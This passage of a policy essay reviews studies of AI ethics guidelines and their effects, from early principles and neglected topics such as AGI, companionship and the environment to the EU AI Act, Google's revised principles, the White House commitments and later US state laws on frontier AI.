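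There is some evidence that the shared wording lasted only while it required little of anyone. In *Talking Past Each Other?* (2024), Evers compared what the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023. While they were discussing voluntary principles, the three shared many assumptions and little conflict surfaced. Once the Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, they began to state conflicting preferences. Evers studied only two companies and doesn't claim to show that the proposal alone caused the change. Still, this is what one would expect if companies and officials had agreed on words such as "fairness" without agreeing on what those words required.

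### What became of the neglected topics

Researchers disagree about how thoroughly the early documents neglected AGI. Schiff and colleagues give the more careful account. They report that few documents raised the topic, and that most of those that did, including ones from the US government in 2016 and an Austrian advisory council in 2018, called the danger uncertain or unrealistic. Hagendorff wrote that none of the 21 guidelines discussed a malevolent AGI or existential threats. That is hard to accept, because the 21 included OpenAI's charter, which is largely about making AGI safe and beneficial, and the Asilomar principles, which, as Floridi and Cowls note, include a warning about AI that repeatedly improves itself.

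Corrêa and colleagues classed only 1.5 per cent of their documents as mainly about long-term risks. They classed another 52 per cent as covering both short-term and long-term problems, but these documents could be about job losses or the environment as well as existential threats. Neither figure measures how many organisations were worried about AGI.

Officials have since taken the subject more seriously. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". The act's accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, covers the risks of people losing control of an AI system and of an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon.

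The documents also say little about AI's effects on people's minds and relationships. Schiff and colleagues suggest that these effects seemed less direct than a loss of privacy, or that the documents' writers thought about ethics in terms of duties and consequences rather than relationships. Hagendorff connects a similar gap to gender. Women made up only 37 per cent of the authors named in the 21 guidelines, and Hagendorff cites the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued that men tend to approach moral problems through rules of justice and women through care for others. The main evidence is that reports from AI Now, a research institute led mostly by women, paid more attention to social relationships. This evidence comes from one organisation, and many of the guidelines name no authors. Part of the gap also arises because the 2021 study excluded documents that were mainly about robots.

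Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, have since made these topics urgent. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, is one of the first laws about them. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, and must tell users that the chatbot is not human if they might reasonably think it is. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The law followed lawsuits by parents whose teenage children had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots.

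Schiff and colleagues worried that topics missing from the agendas of policymakers and leading organisations would be undervalued in public debate and in policy. In this case legislators acted within a few years, although the early documents contained little about it. Lawsuits and public alarm can evidently put a topic on the agenda without much help from ethics guidelines. Misinformation may be similar. Corrêa and colleagues found truthfulness among the least mentioned principles, and remarked in 2023 that generative AI had already made many of the guidelines look outdated.

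Schiff and colleagues' worry about neglected topics is better supported in the case of the environment. Sustainability appeared in only 14 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read. Only one of the 21 guidelines that Hagendorff reviewed dealt with the hidden problems of AI, such as its energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data.

Golpayegani and colleagues found much the same in 13 documents issued between 2018 and 2025, eight by the EU and the rest by the OECD, the G20, the Council of Europe and UN bodies. A legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand, and software grouped related sentences in all 13. The team combined the results into ten themes, from the technical features of AI to principles for governing it across society. These themes are too broad to show whether attention to AGI or companionship had grown.

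EU officials initially wrote about trustworthy AI and ethical principles, but their later texts focus on enforcement, risk categories and technical compliance. Accountability, a core principle for the EU's expert group in 2018, became less prominent. The environment remained a "critical blind spot", and the recent EU documents covered it much less than those of the other international bodies.

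## What effect the documents have, and what predicts it

Whether an AI ethics document succeeds depends on what its writers wanted. A company that publishes principles to improve its brand has succeeded if customers trust it more, even if its engineers work as before. A charity may change how people talk about AI without getting a law passed. Schiff and colleagues warn that it is hard to judge a document's success because motives are hard to establish. They describe the effects a document might have, and then suggest which documents are likely to achieve their aims.

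### Kinds of effect

The overview's best evidence is about how AI ethics documents influence other documents. Malta's government wrote that the Asilomar AI Principles would guide the strategy it was developing. The US government's 2016 research plan quotes the Future of Life Institute, which produced the Asilomar principles, as an inspiration. Governments also read each other's strategies to find a gap in the market. Denmark's planners wrote that the United States and China were investing heavily in AI with little regard for responsibility, ethics or privacy, and that Europe should not copy them.

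A citation shows that officials knew of a document or wanted to appear to, but not that the document changed what they wrote. Schiff and colleagues call this kind of influence preliminary.

An organisation can also change its own practice, for instance by reviewing projects for ethical problems or hiring a more varied staff. In the 2022 chapter, Schiff and colleagues mention that the software company SAP proposed an ethics steering committee and an advisory board. Microsoft proposed appointing "Responsible AI Champions" among its staff, and the US Defense Department's AI centre copied the idea. These are real changes, but having a committee doesn't guarantee that it will ever stop a product.

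A document might also have more diffuse effects, such as changing what customers buy, what universities teach or which research governments fund. Denmark's strategy proposes an ethics label to help consumers choose responsible companies. Organisations that write a document together may later form new partnerships. Computing courses began to include more ethics, but Schiff and colleagues find it difficult to trace that change to particular documents.

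Documents may also influence public debate through what they leave out. Most of those in the 2020 sample contain warnings that AI could increase inequality, but very few discuss social welfare policies that might reduce it. A Finnish working group on AI and jobs wrote that protecting the most vulnerable people had to become a task for social policy, but added that proposals on social policy were outside its mandate. Schiff and colleagues fear that policymakers will overlook this and other topics the documents neglect. But the Finnish group worked for the ministry of economic affairs and employment, so it may have left welfare to another ministry.

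Organisations seem to want their documents to influence law and policy most of all. This effect is also among the hardest to prove, because elections, lobbying and events all influence what governments do.

### The five predictors

Schiff and colleagues propose five features that might make a document more likely to achieve its purpose. In the 2022 chapter they drop one and add another.

| Feature | Why it might help | In the 2022 chapter |
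|---|---|---|
| Engagement with law | Connects principles to existing rules and policies | Kept |
| Specificity | Makes clear who should do what | Kept |
| Reach | Brings the document to more people, who may value it more if others cite it | Dropped |
| Enforceability and monitoring | Scrutiny is costly, so an organisation that is only signaling will avoid it | Kept |
| Iteration and follow-up | Suggests that the organisation means to continue the work | Kept |
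| Public participation | Brings in the views of people other than experts | Added |

Two recommendations about privacy illustrate specificity. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI recommended that Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation study Open Banking, a system that lets customers share their bank data securely with other companies, because the committee thought it might be a model for sharing other personal data. The committee named an organisation and a task, so anyone can check whether the centre did it. Intel's recommendation that robust rules on privacy and cybersecurity should also apply to AI is harder to act on and to check.

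The predictors are hypotheses, because Schiff's team never measured which documents succeeded and so could not compare them with the rest. Some of the features may also be signs of commitment rather than causes of success. A government determined to regulate AI will probably write a detailed document and then pass a law, and its determination could explain both. Schiff and colleagues do not say why they dropped reach, but a good reason is that if an organisation wants to influence others, citations and signatures partly measure its success, so they can't also predict it.

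A small study suggests that policy experts remembered few of the early documents. For *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 American policy experts before October 2023 and asked which efforts to ensure ethical AI they knew of. Two named the OECD's principles, one named the Montréal Declaration, and nobody named the Asilomar principles or *Ethically Aligned Design*. Five named the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. However, the question was about ongoing efforts, so some of the experts may have left out older texts they knew.

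In their 2021 study, Schiff and colleagues measured how many documents engaged with law. A document counted if it discussed at least one law and how that law applied to an ethical problem in AI. More than half of public-sector documents met this standard, compared with one in three from NGOs and one in five from companies.

Schiff and colleagues treat this as an imperfect proxy for how seriously an organisation takes AI ethics. Governments often wrote their documents to prepare for regulation, while companies wrote shorter ones, aimed mainly at customers and focused on complying with existing law. Schiff and colleagues also expected monitoring to matter, and considered coding whether a document planned for it and whether the monitors would come from outside the organisation. But most documents had no such plans, and the few that did described them too vaguely to code reliably.

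### The gene-editing analogy

To support adding participation, Schiff and colleagues compare AI with gene editing. In the 2010s scientists began using CRISPR, a technique for changing DNA, on human embryos. These changes can pass to later generations, and governments, companies and scientific bodies issued many statements on their ethics. In a review of 61 statements from 2015 to 2018, 65 per cent opposed the clinical use of such editing for the time being, 30 per cent took no clear position and 5 per cent were open to exploring it.

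Schiff and colleagues also cite a survey of the law in 39 countries, which found that 29 banned the practice. They attribute the agreement mainly to a robust participatory process. Their main example is a 2018 international summit that involved 500 people, including ethicists and patient representatives.

The 61 statements cannot have caused the bans counted in the 2014 survey, because they were all published after it. The statements' writers may instead have started from laws that already existed. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which prohibits heritable changes to the genome, is a better candidate for a cause. But it is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, so any effect it had is little evidence of what voluntary documents can do.

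The statements didn't prevent the best-known violation either. Days before the 2018 summit, news broke that twins had been born from embryos edited by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sent He to prison.

The analogy with embryo editing would be weak even without the problem of dates. Few companies depended on that one procedure, while large companies and governments have invested heavily in AI, which has many uses. A consensus against any part of AI would therefore be harder to reach and to keep.

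### Do codes change decisions?

An experiment on software developers provides more direct evidence about individual behaviour. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professionals to imagine starting a job as a lead developer. They told about half the participants that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the rest that its culture was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and showed them a short version of the code. All participants then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions programmers had posted online or from recent scandals.

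The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

Hagendorff overstated the result of this experiment by citing it as evidence that ethics codes have almost no effect. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the control group had also heard that the company valued ethics. Reading a code once is also different from working for years under one that managers enforce. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found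 no effect.

They also found that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to write the software. A known scandal may persuade people better than a list of principles. But the researchers did not decide who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

### From the EU's guidelines to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the strongest case of a voluntary document influencing a law. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements that include human oversight, transparency and technical robustness. When the Commission proposed the act in 2021, it wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from these guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The final act's introductory text lists all seven again, as principles.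 The act's definition of an AI system also closely follows the one the OECD adopted in 2023 when it revised its recommendation on AI.

The guidelines had several of the features that Schiff and colleagues recommend, including a checklist for organisations, which the expert group revised after the trial. They also had an advantage missing from the list of predictors. The Commission chose the experts, and only the Commission can propose EU laws, as Weichert and colleagues point out. The Asilomar principles had no such route into law, and making them more specific would not have given them one.

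The act also had sources other than the guidelines. Golpayegani and colleagues think its approach to risk extends existing health and safety rules for products, and they find a strong legacy of EU data protection law in it. They also identified 75 concepts in six international documents, including the guidelines, the OECD's recommendation and the act, and 18 of these appeared in all six. We can't tell from shared concepts which document an idea came from, but we can from the Commission's own account. The guidelines very probably influenced what the act requires of high-risk systems, but it is less clear that they influenced the decision to legislate.

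### Google's principles

Google's AI Principles of June 2018 are a test of what a company's promises can do without outside enforcement. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published the principles a few days later. They included a list of applications Google would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The protest led to both the withdrawal from Maven and the principles, which came too late to have caused the withdrawal.

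Google's principles do seem to have influenced a later decision. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. In 2022 it won a share of the contract's successor.

In February 2025 Google replaced the list of forbidden applications with a more general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. In a post announcing the change, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI amid global competition.

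Specificity did help people see what Google had taken out of the 2018 list, but nobody outside the company could stop the change. The case also complicates the prediction about iteration. Schiff and colleagues assume that an organisation returns to a document to improve it or carry it out, but Google returned to its principles and weakened them.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, and report publicly on capabilities and risks. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

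In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then checked what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator its documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

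These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some commitments also suited some companies badly. Several signatories mostly do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be precise, aimed at particular kinds of company and open to public verification. This overlaps with what Schiff and colleagues wrote about specificity and monitoring. But Wang and colleagues' study does not test the effect of either, because all 16 companies signed much the same text and nobody monitored them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, perhaps because they are large developers with more safety staff and more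 to report. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the companies would have done the same things without signing.

### Voluntary promises gain enforcement

Since then, American states have begun to turn some voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, describes a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits from 2028, and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

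The findings at the start of California's SB 53 give some evidence of what influenced its legislators. They noted that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The legislators thus had an existing practice to use as a model, and reason to act because it fell short. But the frameworks they had in mind were mostly company policies from 2023 onwards, rather than the broad ethics documents of 2016 to 2019. The law was also informed by a report from a group of experts, whose advice Governor Gavin Newsom had sought after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. New York's law drew on California's.

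Schiff and colleagues expected documents to work better if they described how someone would monitor and enforce them. In these states, companies wrote their frameworks without enforcement, and legislators later imposed it.

The federal government still relies on voluntary promises but has added deadlines. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. A November 2026 note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

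The outside auditors are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. But the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. If the companies do hire them, it will be fairly clear that the accord was the cause, since it set the deadline. It is too early to know whether the auditors will change how anyone develops AI.

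### Schiff's later view

In a later chapter, the 2020 paper's lead author focuses less on individual documents and more on the institutions around them. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, describes five choices that governments and companies face: how far to centralise authority, how strictly to monitor and enforce, whether rules should adapt quickly or last, how much control to leave to companies, and whether to concentrate on a few technical problems or a wide range of social harms.

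Schiff compares four systems that combine these choices differently. In aviation, a UN agency sets safety standards, national authorities enforce them, and inspections are extensive. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries set their own targets, and most have missed them because nobody can enforce them. Organic food depends largely on private certifiers, some of them hired by the producers they inspect. In open-source software, volunteers follow shared norms and can check one another's code, but there is no formal enforcement.

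Schiff thinks international AI governance most resembles climate governance, because governments agree on principles, such as those of the OECD and UNESCO, and then do much as they like at home. Auditing looks more like organic food certification, because private firms lead it and some also consult for the companies they assess. The White House accord carries a similar risk if the six companies can choose lenient auditors. Schiff thinks auditing and certification could still work if designed well, and regards this as one of the main open questions.

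Auditors can check some promises by testing software for bias or looking for missing safety reports, but they have no comparable test for whether AI has made a society more unequal. Schiff et al. therefore expect regulation to concentrate on bias, transparency, privacy and safety. They expect progress on inequality and workers' rights to depend more on campaigners, journalists and wider social reforms.
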